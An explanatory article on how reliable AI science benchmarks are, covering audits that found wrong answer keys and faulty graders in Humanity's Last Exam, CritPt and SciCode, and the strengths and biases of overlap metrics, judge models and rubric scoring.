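One CritPt challenge left out a formula needed to determine the answer. The task was to calculate the lowest energy of the Kitaev honeycomb model, a theoretical magnet whose spins sit on a honeycomb lattice, to three decimal places when every coupling strength is 1. Some physicists write the formula for the energy with Pauli matrices and others with spin operators, which are half as large. The formula contains products of two of them, so the two conventions give results that differ by a factor of four. A language model could therefore miss the reference answer even if it did everything else right.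 The auditors fixed the question by adding the formula.

Other reference answers were wrong. A question in Humanity's Last Exam asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where the angles are between stars in an observer's sky. The key gave −√2, but the ratio cannot be negative because no cosine exceeds 1. The reference solution's algebra was right, but its last line contained an arithmetic error. The model's answer, 2 − √2, was correct.

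The model did make real mistakes. Ansari and colleagues looked at 45 questions in the corrected sets on which it gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts. On one question, it correctly found three factors, 48, 16 and 128, in all four attempts, but then added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the factors.

#### How far the result holds

The scores before and after the audit mostly come from different sets of questions. For four of the benchmarks, the team deleted the questions it judged faulty. These had been selected from questions that GPT-5.6 Sol failed, and deleting failed questions raises any score. If the model had scored zero on the 86 questions dropped from Humanity's Last Exam, dropping them would by itself have raised its score from 47% to 82%, slightly above the 79% it later reached. The deletions could therefore account for the whole rise, and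 its meaning depends on whether those 86 questions really were faulty. The team points out that the model had often answered such questions correctly but was marked wrong because the answer key was wrong.

On PHYBench the same calculation raises the score only from 26.5% to about 30%, so the new grader must account for most of the rise to 90%. CMT-Benchmark offers the cleanest comparison because the team used the same judge model throughout and kept 49 of the 50 questions, 29 of them after repairs. The score still rose from 61% to 87%.

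On the four benchmarks where the audit began with rejected answers, it also did not check the accepted ones, so it would have missed any wrong answer that matched a wrong key. The auditors attributed 95% of the 250 rejected answers on those benchmarks to faulty questions, keys or graders, but this is not the benchmarks' overall error rate. They found 143 faulty questions among these cases, which means that at least 28% of all 502 questions in the four sets were faulty. The audit counted a flawed question as a benchmark error even if the model's answer was also wrong, so the model was not necessarily right in 95% of these cases.

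Two reviewers labelled 196 of the 250 cases, and they chose the same label for 71% of them. Most of the disagreements were about whether the question or the grader was at fault. The reviewers disagreed about whether the model was at fault in only 22 cases, so the main finding is more reliable than it would seem from the 71% agreement rate. However, every reviewer saw a preliminary review written by an AI system, which may have made them more likely to agree.

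CritPt's results are the hardest to interpret because its official reference answers are secret. The auditors solved the problems themselves, with one specialist per problem, and graded the models against their own solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% on the 56 challenges they reviewed, before they repaired any questions. Even if it had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66% overall, about twice the published 32%. Most of the gap must therefore come from differences in answer keys, graders or run conditions, but outsiders cannot tell which without seeing the official answers. The specialists were allowed to use AI tools, and any mistake they shared with a tool could have raised the models' scores. In a separate check by Anthropic, which the team cites, the company's Fable 5.1 also scored high, at 88%, after experts had corrected 31 of the problem statements.

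### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

Phan and colleagues wanted Humanity's Last Exam to contain questions that the models of late 2024 could not answer. Contributors first tried each question on several leading models, and a short-answer question went forward only if every model failed. Some 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this screening. Reviewers with graduate degrees then chose among them. The team acknowledges that it did not expect reviewers to verify each solution in full, because many questions were too specialised.

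In July 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for scientists, used its literature-search program and independent experts to check 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam. About 30% of the official answers contradicted peer-reviewed papers, about 50% had support, and the other 20% depended on interpretation (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

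The exam's makers replied in their January 2026 *Nature* paper. In their own audit, students from leading American universities solved a sample of 200 questions in full, and the auditors, organisers and original authors discussed each suspected error until they agreed. The final disagreement rate was 15.4%. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions found a rate of about 18%.

The benchmark's makers explained the lower figures by arguing that each question needs several reviewers, because one expert may reject an answer without knowing about an old paper that supports it. Their own figure of 18% would have risen to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result, if a single dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question. They also argued that some questions draw on hands-on laboratory experience that no paper records, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the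 most plausible of the listed options.

The 25% figure suggests that the two sides saw much the same questions but disagreed about how much doubt makes a question faulty. The argument about laboratory experience is weaker. An answer based on unpublished experience may be right, but if other experts cannot confirm it, grading a model against it reveals little about the model.

#### HLE-Verified

Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, the company behind the Qwen models, then reviewed the entire exam in *HLE-Verified* (2026). Outside experts judged each question, models attempted it eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. For questions that seemed repairable, two independent groups proposed corrections and the in-house experts settled on a version, which gave 1,143 repaired questions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain because the experts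 disagreed or lacked the specialist knowledge to decide.

These decisions can be close, as with one computer science question about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. The question asked what share of the draft the second model should accept if both are the same model. The original key said less than 100%, because graphics processors introduce tiny numerical differences between the two calculations. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, the theoretical value, but an engineer who has run this check on real hardware might still defend the original key.

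Many of the 1,143 repairs changed only the worked explanation, which graders ignore. Score changes suggest that the wording or answer changed in about a quarter of the text-only questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52% on those questions and from 33% to 43% on the full text-only exam. A 38-point gain on a quarter of the questions would raise the overall score by about 10 points. Most of the other models' gains imply a similar share.

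The corrections left the seven models in the main results in the same order, apart from a tie that broke, because faulty questions had lowered all their scores by similar amounts. The gains in score may be somewhat too large, because the team used models' answers both to spot suspicious questions and to suggest repairs.

The audits of the exam arrive at very different rates:

| Who checked | Questions | Result |
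|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | Sample of 200, all subjects | 15.4% disputed |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | About 18% disputed, or 25% by a single reviewer's objection |
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | About 30% contradicted by papers |
| Ansari and colleagues | 202 in physics | At least 43% faulty |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | 46% repaired, 28% uncertain |

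The audits covered different subjects and used different standards for what counts as an error. The physics auditors counted any missing assumption that the answer depended on, and the Alibaba team counted flawed explanations. Even by the makers' own figure, about one question in seven is open to dispute.

### When correct code fails the test

Tests that run a model's code also depend on reference values, even though they seem more objective than comparing answers. SciCode asks models to write programs for research problems, such as simulating light in a lens system. By mid-2026 the best models had stopped improving at around 60% of its subproblems. For *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) reworked the science behind all 65 test problems and found 263 defects, 192 of which could make the benchmark reject correct code.

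The most common defect was a test that required a particular convention when the question did not specify one. One problem asks for a matrix factorisation that has two valid forms, which differ in a sign, but the test accepted only one of them. In 33 cases the reference value was wrong. Another 22 tests depended on random numbers, and one of these, a simulation of the helium atom, effectively required the program to draw the same random sequence as the reference program. The repaired test checks whether the average energy is close to the known value. Some tolerances were too strict for any correct program. One test allowed a relative difference of only 10⁻¹⁵, which ordinary rounding error can exceed.

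SciCode's scoring rules increased the effect of these defects. Each problem is a chain of subproblems, and a model gets credit for the problem only if it passes all of them, so a single defective subproblem can make a model fail the whole problem. If a model has a 95% chance of passing each of four independent subproblems, it completes the problem 81% of the time. At 60% per subproblem, it does so only 13% of the time.

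After the corrections, the scores of twelve models from 2026 rose from 45–60% to 84–98% on subproblems and from 9–27% to 69–92% on whole problems. ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro fell from first to sixth on whole problems, although it had led by only one problem and most models were run only once.

Hu and colleagues tightened eight tests that had been too lenient, so they did not look only for errors that lowered the models' scores. But they did all the reviews themselves, and some of their changes added information to the questions. They say this information was necessary and left the science as hard as before. Nobody has yet tested that claim with a blind review by outside experts.

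### Why wrong keys matter more as models improve

A benchmark with a few wrong keys can serve well for weak models and badly for strong ones. Let e be the share of questions with wrong keys and a the share of sound questions that the model solves. Let m be the chance that its answer matches a wrong key. The failures then come from two places:

failures on sound questions = (1 − e)(1 − a)

failures caused by wrong keys = e(1 − m)

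The share of questions that a model fails because of wrong keys does not depend on how well the model answers sound questions. If 5% of the keys are wrong and the model's answers match 5% of those wrong keys, then wrong keys cause failures on 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75% of all questions.

| Sound questions solved | Failures on sound questions | Failures caused by wrong keys | Wrong keys' share of all failures |
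|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 4.75% | 9% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 4.75% | 33% |
| 98% | 1.9% | 4.75% | 71% |

For the strongest model in the table, most of the apparent mistakes come from errors in the answer key. This is one reason audits of mid-2026 models so often attribute apparent mistakes to the benchmarks.

Progress also becomes harder to see. A model that improves from 98% to 99% on sound questions halves its real failure rate, but its measured failure rate falls only from 6.65% to 5.7%, or by one seventh. On a benchmark of 200 questions, that is about two fewer failures.

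Wrong keys can reverse a ranking. The 98% model above would score 93.35%. A model that solves only 96% of the sound questions but matches half of the wrong keys would score 93.7% and rank higher. It might match them because it reproduces a common misconception that the question writers also held, or because its training data included the key.

#### Keeping only the questions that models fail

When benchmark makers discard every question that a model can answer, they can raise the share of wrong answer keys among the questions that remain. Suppose 5% of draft questions have wrong keys, and the model used as a filter solves 90% of the others. The sound questions that it fails, which are kept, make up 9.5% of all drafts. Nearly all the questions with wrong keys are also kept, because a correct answer to them is marked wrong, and these make up another 4.75%. A third of the remaining questions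 therefore have wrong keys. A better filter model increases this share. If it solves 98% of the sound questions, 71% of those that remain have wrong keys.

The figures for Humanity's Last Exam show that the effect could be large. About 19% of the attempts got past the models. If 5% of all attempts had wrong keys and 95% of those got through, wrong keys would account for about a quarter of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers. This is only an illustration, because contributors may have tried several versions of the same question and the reviewers removed most of the 13,000. Ríos also traces the exam's errors to this selection rule. *FrontierScience* used a similar filter, so its keys need the same checks.

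Benchmark makers who select for hard questions can reduce errors in the answer key by asking a second expert to solve each remaining question before seeing the key. Auditors who check only the answers marked wrong will find many wrong keys, but they would also have to check a random sample of the answers marked correct to learn how often a model gets credit for matching a wrong key.

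## Scoring free-text answers by word overlap and by judge models

Many scientific questions call for an explanation or a literature survey, which a grader cannot simply match to an answer key. Benchmarks score long-form answers automatically in two main ways. An overlap metric measures how similar an answer's words, or numerical representations of them, are to those of a reference answer. A judge model scores an answer or picks the better of two. Overlap metrics are older and cost almost nothing to run. Judge models are more flexible, but their mistakes are harder to predict.

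### How overlap metrics work

Token F1 counts shared words. (Tokens are the units into which a program splits a text, and here they are simply words.)

precision = shared words / words in the answer

recall = shared words / words in the reference answer

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Word-overlap F1 can score a wrong answer much higher than a correct one. Suppose the reference answer is "The enzyme is active at low pH". A model that answers "The enzyme is not active at low pH" contradicts the reference but includes all seven of its words, so precision is 7/8, recall is 7/7 and F1 is 0.93. Another model's answer, "The enzyme still works in acidic conditions", is correct but shares only "the" and "enzyme" with the reference, so its F1 is 0.29.

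ROUGE is a family of metrics that Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004 for evaluating summaries. The basic version looks for sequences of n words:

ROUGE-n = the reference's n-word sequences that also occur in the answer / all n-word sequences in the reference

Counting single words gives the false answer about the enzyme full marks, because every word of the reference occurs in it. Counting pairs of words still gives it 5/6, since the added "not" breaks up only "is active", while the correct paraphrase gets 1/6. ROUGE-L, another version, finds the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, instead measures how many of the answer's word sequences occur in the reference, and it penalises answers that are too short.

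BERTScore, from 2020, tries to get past differences in wording. A language model converts each word into a vector, a long list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. Words with similar uses get vectors that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how close they are, up to a maximum of 1. For each of the m words in the reference, the program finds the closest word in the answer and then averages these similarities:

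recall = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(rᵢ, aⱼ)

Here rᵢ and aⱼ are the vectors of the reference's i-th word and the answer's j-th word. Precision does the same for each word in the answer, and F1 combines the two as before. "Works" can now get credit for resembling "active". But negation is still a problem, because seven of the eight words in the false answer have a near-identical match, and one poorly matched word barely lowers the average.

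### How overlap scores compare with experts' judgements

*A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) was the first targeted study of how to evaluate long answers, though the models it used are now outdated. The team hired experts in seven fields, including biology, physics and chemistry, to choose between pairs of answers to questions from Reddit. Some pairs consisted of a popular human answer and one from GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT. The experts needed 15 to 30 minutes per question, and 260 judgements cost $845. None of the 12 automatic metrics tested reliably matched the experts' overall preferences, although some tracked narrower qualities such as coherence.

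The experts preferred GPT-3's answer to the popular human one 62% of the time. A metric that used the human answers as references would therefore have given GPT-3 lower scores for differing from answers that the experts often liked less. The experts also disagreed with each other, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Xu and colleagues attribute this to experts valuing different qualities in an answer.

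Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond BLEU*, trained language models to answer questions about descriptions of plants, and a biodiversity expert rated 100 of the answers. When asked for the colour of the hairs on the underside of the leaflets, a model answered, "The underside of the leaflets is covered with semi-erect, fairly dense white hairs." The expert gave this answer 5 out of 5 for accuracy, but it scored only 22% on ROUGE-L.

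The score is low because the model's answer and the reference answer, "The hairs are white", share at most two words in the same order ("the" and "white"). The model's answer has 14 words if "semi-erect" counts as two, and the reference has four. Precision is therefore 2/14 and recall is 2/4, so F1 is 0.22. The model lost most of its marks for answering in a full sentence with some extra detail.

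Over all 100 answers, the correlation with the expert's accuracy ratings was 0.22 for BLEU, 0.29 for ROUGE-L and 0.32 for BERTScore. Only one expert rated the answers, and the average accuracy rating was 4.74 out of 5. Because nearly every answer was right, the ratings varied little, and the correlations would probably be higher on a set with more mistakes. Some reference answers were also poor. One question asked only about the base of a leaf, but the reference answer also described the tip, and a correct answer lost marks for leaving the tip out.

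#### Better references for patients' questions

Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, got more encouraging results with medical questions. They collected answers from 28 AI systems to 100 questions that patients or their relatives had asked about a hospital stay. Each system had an excerpt from the clinical notes and had to answer in 75 words. Three experts judged each of the 2,800 answers on whether it answered the question, used the evidence in the notes, and used general medical knowledge. Soni and Demner-Fushman then ranked the systems by the experts' judgements and by each metric.

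With answers written by clinicians as references, BERTScore ranked the systems much as the experts did when judging whether the systems answered the question. Kendall's tau was 0.56, which means the two rankings put about 78% of the pairs of systems in the same order. When BLEU compared the answers with the relevant sentences of the notes instead, tau was −0.39, so BLEU ordered most pairs the opposite way from the experts.

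The experts' comments suggest why. Many of the worst answers rephrased the notes without addressing the patient's question, and copying from the notes raises an overlap score. The experts also ranked answers by whether they used the evidence in the notes. BLEU against the notes was useful here, correlating positively with their rankings (0.31 to 0.44, depending on how the researchers combined the experts' labels).

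A clinician has to write only one answer per question, which can be reused for any number of systems, so this takes far less work than judging 2,800 answers. But the result holds for rankings of whole systems, whereas Nainia and colleagues looked at individual answers. A hospital could use such a metric to shortlist systems, but the study gives no reason to trust it to judge whether a particular patient got a good answer.

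### How a judge model scores an answer

*YESciEval* (D'Souza, Babaei Giglou and Münch, 2025) describes a typical prompt for a judge model. The prompt first explains the task under test, which here is to answer a research question from the abstracts of several papers. It then gives the model the role of evaluator, names one quality to assess, such as correctness, and defines each score from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). It ends with an output format and instructions to be objective and keep to the source material. The judge gets the question, the abstracts and the answer with the prompt, and returns a score and a short reason for it. D'Souza and colleagues repeated this for nine qualities, including readability, completeness and relevance.

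Many benchmark makers ask for a choice between two answers instead. This avoids having to define a 4 or a 5, but it requires more comparisons: ten systems make 45 pairs for every question. A statistical model then turns the choices into a ranking. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, each system has a strength, and

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the two strengths. Equal strengths give 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. A program finds the strengths that best fit all the observed choices.

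Judge models can give considerably different results when they see texts together rather than separately. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared research questions written by language models with questions that published computer science papers had pursued. Two judge models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rated how non-obvious each question was. When they scored the questions separately, both judges put GPT-5.5's best question above the published one in 27% of cases. When they saw the same questions together, this rose to 49%, mainly because there were fewer ties.

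The order of the answers can also affect pairwise judging. A judge might choose whichever answer comes first when it can't tell two answers apart. To detect this, an evaluator runs each comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time, and records a tie if the judge's choice changes. If a judge recognises the better answer in 70% of pairs and picks the first answer in the rest, its choice will change in exactly that 30%. Putting the answers in random order requires only one run per comparison and stops either system from benefiting on average, but the verdicts on that 30% are then random and can't be distinguished from real ones.

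The evaluator must also decide whether to give the judge model only the question and answer, or to include a reference answer or relevant papers as well.

### Biases of judge models

#### Length and detail

*InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the length of a text can affect its score. The team built a database of condensed findings from AI papers, which language models used to propose research ideas. The team had each idea written as a short card and as a longer plan with the same core idea, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored both. For one version of the system, the average soundness score rose from 3.79 out of 5 for the cards to 4.08 for the plans. Scores for the importance of the problem fell slightly, so the judges did not simply reward length.

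Part of the rise in soundness scores may be deserved. The longer plans spelled out assumptions and mechanisms and sometimes added evidence, and readers have more reason to call an argument sound when they can see its steps. But a system that writes at length can also score higher on soundness than a terser one with equally good ideas, which is a problem when comparing systems.

Human judges also tend to favour longer answers. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where researchers ask questions about the scientific literature and vote for the better of two answers. The team added answer length to the Bradley–Terry model and found that longer answers won more votes even after allowing for the strength of the language models. The effect was a little over half as large as on Chatbot Arena, a similar site for the general public (a coefficient of 0.141 against 0.25).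 If researchers favour longer answers, checking a judge model against their votes will not fully reveal its preference for length.

#### Style

Automated scorers can underrate good scientific explanations that are poorly worded. Feser and Tschisgale tested this in *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (2026), using 116 short texts by German ninth-graders. The pupils had to explain why two astronauts whose radio has failed can hear each other only when their helmets touch. An expert first rated the physics and the language separately. GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini and nine specially trained programs then scored the physics.

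All eleven graders tended to score the physics too low when the language was weaker, and the effect was statistically significant for five. A drop of one point on the five-level language scale multiplied the odds of too low a score by 1.3 to 3.9. The opposite error, extra credit for elegant writing, was clear in only two of the trained programs and in neither language model.

The study suggests a risk for benchmarks that compare models with people, because judges might mark down a scientist's hurried notes for the writing rather than the science. It doesn't show that judges overrate fluent answers from other models, since the texts were written by pupils and language models rarely write that badly.

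#### A judge's own model family

A judge model might also favour its own answers or those of related models, perhaps because they resemble what it would have written. D'Souza and colleagues tested for this bias by having four open models answer the same questions and then judge all the answers. They found no such bias, and all four judges gave Qwen 2.5's answers the highest average scores.

Liu and colleagues' scores are less conclusive. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both rated ideas on contribution, importance, soundness and novelty. For ideas that GPT-6 Astra had generated with the team's multi-agent method, its average score was 0.51 points higher than Opus 5.5's. For ideas from four other models, the difference between the two judges was only 0.23 to 0.36 points. The larger difference could reflect a mild preference for its own work, but Opus 5.5 also rated GPT-6 Astra's ideas the best,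 so GPT-6 Astra may just give high scores more readily.

In the study of research questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote out the research questions from the published papers and later served as one of the judges. It still preferred GPT-5.5's questions to the ones it had worded itself. Together, these results do not support a general rule that judges favour text from their own model family, though using judges from at least two companies is a simple precaution.

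#### Leniency

D'Souza and colleagues were mainly concerned that judge models are too generous. They deliberately damaged model-written answers to 421 research questions. To test judgements of correctness, for example, they added a sentence from an answer on a related topic (subtle damage) or a piece of sports news (extreme damage). One answer about nitrogen fixation in the Pacific Ocean ended with the result of the 2024 Olympic basketball final. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, still gave the answers with sports news an average of more than 4 out of 5 for correctness.

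The team then trained this model to be stricter. Training on damaged answers alone made it score good answers too low. After training on both damaged and undamaged answers, it gave good answers fairly high scores, subtly damaged answers about 3, and extremely damaged answers about 1.

These were roughly the scores the team had told it to give, and the team tested it on the same types of damage. The experiment shows that a small judge can learn to detect an intruding sentence, but not whether it would detect an error that a scientist cares about, like the missing main test in the Langley study. No human rated the damaged answers, and people might not agree that one line about basketball reduces an otherwise accurate answer to a 1 for correctness.

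### Marking an answer the judge could not have given

A judge model often has to mark answers to questions that it would get wrong itself. Results from computer architecture, the design of processors and memory systems, show that a reference answer can make up for much of this weakness. In *QuArch*, Prakash, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had ten models answer 100 free-response questions from their benchmark. Eleven experts marked the 925 answers, with up to three experts per question, and the majority verdict counted. The judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, was given the reference answers.

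| | Experts: correct | Experts: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: correct** | 453 | 47 |
| **Judge: incorrect** | 51 | 374 |

The judge agreed with the experts on 827 of the 925 answers, or 89.4%. The experts agreed with each other on 90.9%, and a third expert settled the other 84 answers. (The paper's introduction gives 85.5% and 90.8% instead.) About half of the answers were right, so chance alone would produce agreement only about half the time, and Cohen's kappa works out at 0.79. The judge's errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out, so it passed 54.1% of the answers, close to the experts' 54.5%.

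When the same model had to answer the benchmark's reasoning questions itself, it got only 52% right, so it was far better at marking answers than at producing them. With a reference answer, the model can mark by comparing two texts, which language models do much better than solving problems in computer architecture.

A judge model without a reference answer must work out the right answer itself, and may make the same mistake as the model it is judging. In Chandak and colleagues' mathematics experiment, a judge model graded much less reliably without a reference answer than with one.

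In Prakash and colleagues' study, the experts could mark an answer as partly correct, but the analysis counted such answers as incorrect. The 89.4% therefore doesn't measure how well partial credit is assigned, which is harder than deciding whether an answer is right. This limit matters for long answers.

### Judging literature answers without a reference

*SciArena* tests judge models on questions that have no reference answer. When a researcher asks a question, the site finds up to 30 relevant passages from papers and gives them to two randomly chosen models. Each model writes an answer with citations, and a program removes bullet points and other formatting that might sway the vote. Zhao and colleagues collected 20,832 votes. The 102 researchers in the first phase came from the natural sciences, healthcare, engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, and each had published at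 least two peer-reviewed papers.

The team then built a test for judge models, SciArena-Eval, from 2,000 votes with a clear winner. The judge saw the question and both answers and had to pick the answer the researcher had preferred. The preferred answer was on the left side of the screen in half of the votes and on the right in the other half, so a judge that always picked the same side would score 50%.

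The best judge, OpenAI's o3, matched 65.1% of the votes. GPT-5 matched 63.2% with high reasoning effort and 60.6% with medium effort, and the weakest judge, Llama 4 Maverick, matched 57.5%. All of these models date from 2025. Liu and colleagues found that stronger judges agree better with experts, so current models might do better, although GPT-5 did slightly worse than the older o3.

Researchers' votes are partly a matter of taste. On a separate sample of 400 pairs, a second expert from a similar field agreed with the first 82% of the time, and experts who voted again at least two weeks later repeated 94% of their own choices. Even a perfect judge could not be expected to match every vote, but the best judge model still agreed with the experts less often than a second expert did, by 17 percentage points.

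The researchers' votes seem to reflect more than how polished an answer looks. They tended to prefer answers whose citations supported the text and to mark down answers whose citations were irrelevant or contradicted it. Users of a general search site liked both kinds of citation about equally. Adding more citations made little difference to the researchers' votes.

A judge that matches 65% of votes can still be useful for ranking models if its errors don't depend on which model wrote the answer. Suppose researchers prefer model A to model B in 60% of pairs. The judge would then choose A in 0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 53% of them. It still ranks A first, but A's margin over an even split shrinks from 10 percentage points to 3, so the evaluator needs about eleven times as many comparisons to detect it with the same confidence. If the judge's errors do depend on the model, for example because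 A writes longer answers, the ranking may be wrong, and more comparisons would make it look more certain without correcting it.

### Judging research ideas

Ideas for new research are even harder to score, because nobody yet knows whether they will work. The two studies that most directly compare judge models with experts have opposite results.

Liu and colleagues had three experts score 72 ideas from 12 areas of AI research on six qualities, among them importance, soundness and novelty. The experts did not know which system had produced each idea. Averaged over the six qualities, the experts' scores had a correlation of 0.57 with each other and 0.59 with those of GPT-6 Astra, one of five judge models. The lowest correlation with the experts among the five was 0.43, for Qwen3.8-27B. GPT-6 Astra matched the experts about as well as they matched each other on every quality except soundness.

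The result suggests that a strong judge model from late 2026 can do about as well as an additional expert on this kind of material. It doesn't show that the model judges better than a person, because a difference of 0.02 across 72 ideas could easily be due to chance.

Sinhahajari and colleagues tested judges on 50 pairs of research questions from language processing and machine learning. Each pair contained a published question and one from GPT-5.5, and two experts and two judge models decided which was less obvious.

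| | GPT-5.5's question | Published question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert 1** | 7 | 39 | 4 |
| **Expert 2** | 19 | 28 | 3 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 41 | 4 | 5 |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Pro** | 26 | 9 | 15 |

Both experts preferred the published questions, but both judge models preferred GPT-5.5's. The experts agreed with each other 60% of the time, while agreement between an expert and a judge model ranged from 22% to 40%.

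The 22% agreement is no worse than chance, because two graders with such different preferences would rarely agree at random. Given the totals in the table, Expert 1 and Gemini would agree on about 19% of the pairs even if both ignored the individual questions. Cohen's kappa is between 0.03 and 0.06 for the four combinations of expert and judge, which is almost no agreement beyond chance, and only about 0.21 for the two experts. With such a small sample, the evidence that both experts prefer the published questions is stronger than the evidence that they agree on any particular pair.

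The set-up also helped GPT-5.5, because it wrote five questions for each published one and the judges' result used only the highest-scoring of the five. If all six questions were equally good and the judge scored them at random without ties, one of GPT-5.5's would score highest 5/6 of the time, or 83%, which is close to Gemini's 82%. This rule may therefore explain part of the judges' apparent preference for GPT-5.5's questions, but it cannot explain why the experts preferred the published ones.

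The experts complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and stayed too close to a single background paper. The researchers first tried to measure this by comparing numerical representations of the texts, much as BERTScore does, but the published questions turned out to be slightly more similar to the background papers than GPT-5.5's were. Similarity of wording evidently had little to do with narrowness. The researchers then had Gemini rate how closely each question was tied to one source, on a scale from 0 to 3. Even the broadest of GPT-5.5's five questions averaged 1.35, compared with 0.47 for the published ones. Gemini could detect the narrowness when prompted to look for it, which is one reason many benchmark makers use rubrics.

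A third study found a milder difference between ways of evaluating ideas. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) developed a method that looks for plausible combinations of concepts that existing researchers are unlikely to think of. People's average ratings of its ideas equalled those for the strongest competing method. Its ideas did better when the team compared them on coherent originality, and when it compared research reports that an automated pipeline had produced from the ideas. Depending on which test it reported, the team could have called the method either equal or superior.

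### Does agreement fall from correctness to novelty?

The studies use different measures, so each judge is best compared with the experts in the same study. The kappas in the table follow from the published counts, except the one for agreement between SciArena's experts. Zhao and colleagues calculated that one with a version of kappa that treats some disagreements as worse than others.

| Study | Quality judged | Reference answer? | Judge and experts | Between experts |
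|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues | Correctness | Yes | kappa 0.79 | kappa about 0.82 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Overall preference | No | kappa 0.30 | kappa 0.76 |
| Liu and colleagues | Six qualities of ideas | No | correlation 0.59 | correlation 0.57 |
| Sinhahajari and colleagues | Non-obviousness | No | kappa 0.03–0.06 | kappa 0.21 |

Agreement between judge models and experts falls from correctness to overall preference to non-obviousness. But the judge has a reference answer only for correctness, and Chandak and colleagues' experiment shows that removing the reference can by itself reduce agreement a good deal, even when the judge is still assessing only correctness. The experts also agree less with each other about non-obviousness, so some of the fall comes from the question rather than the judge.

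Liu and colleagues' result does not fit a steady decline, since their best judge kept up with the experts on novelty but had trouble with soundness. This may be because their judge was newer than the others, or because GPT-6 Astra had generated all 72 ideas in the comparison with experts. A constant shift doesn't affect correlation, so a judge could give every model-generated idea half a point too much and still correlate just as well with the experts on those ideas. But the same half point would decide many comparisons between a model's question and a published one. Both results could then be right, and a judge that ranks model-generated ideas sensibly could still be wrong when it puts them above human researchers' ideas.

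Soundness is hard to score for a different reason. To judge whether a plan would work, a reader has to fill in steps that the text leaves out, and readers may fill them in differently. In Liu and colleagues' study, the experts agreed least on soundness, and its score rose most clearly when the same idea was described at greater length. A longer plan leaves fewer gaps, which makes it easier to score but doesn't make the experiment more likely to succeed.

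## Breaking quality into a checklist of criteria

A rubric replaces the hard question of whether an answer is good with twenty or more easier ones. Whoever writes the criteria decides most of what matters in an answer, whereas asking for one overall score leaves that to the judge model.

### How a rubric produces a score

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai et al., 2025) describes the method in full. The benchmark covers law and finance, but science benchmarks work in much the same way. For each of 1,100 tasks, a professional in the field wrote a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria. Each criterion had to cover one point, contain all the information needed to mark it, and have a yes-or-no answer that most readers would agree on. The professional gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 10, or from −1 to −10 if it described a fault, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code.

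A judge model then marks each criterion separately as present or absent, and a program computes the score:

score = (weights of all criteria present, including faults) / (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose a rubric has three merits worth 10, 5 and 3 points and one fault worth −4. An answer with the first two merits and the fault scores (10 + 5 − 4) / 18, or 61%. An answer with many faults can score below zero. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks, with a minimum of zero.

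Akyürek and colleagues took this formula from HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with 48,562 criteria.

### A plan without its control

Suppose a task asks for an experiment to test whether a drug slows the growth of tumour cells. The drug is dissolved in a solvent that can itself harm cells, so the experiment needs a control group that receives only the solvent. Without it, nobody could tell whether the drug or the solvent had slowed the growth. The rubric has 25 criteria worth one point each. One is for including this control, and the others cover details such as the doses, the number of repeats and the statistical test.

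The first plan leaves out the control and one minor detail. It meets 23 criteria and scores 92%. The second plan includes the control but leaves out five minor details, so it scores 80%. If a laboratory ran both plans as written, only the second would answer the question. Other scoring rules give different results:

| Scoring rule | Plan without the control | Sound plan |
|---|---|---|
| All 25 criteria worth 1 point | 92% | 80% |
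| Control worth 10 points | 68% | 85% |
| All worth 1 point, with 10 points off for a result nobody could interpret | 52% | 80% |
| Critical error limits the score to 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Every criterion required | Fail | Fail |

The sound plan meets four fewer of the other criteria, so it scores higher than the flawed one once the control is worth more than four points. But weighting rarely makes a single criterion decisive. If the pass mark is 70%, an otherwise perfect plan that leaves out the control fails only if the control carries more than 30% of the points. With 24 other criteria worth one point each, the control would have to be worth 11 points.

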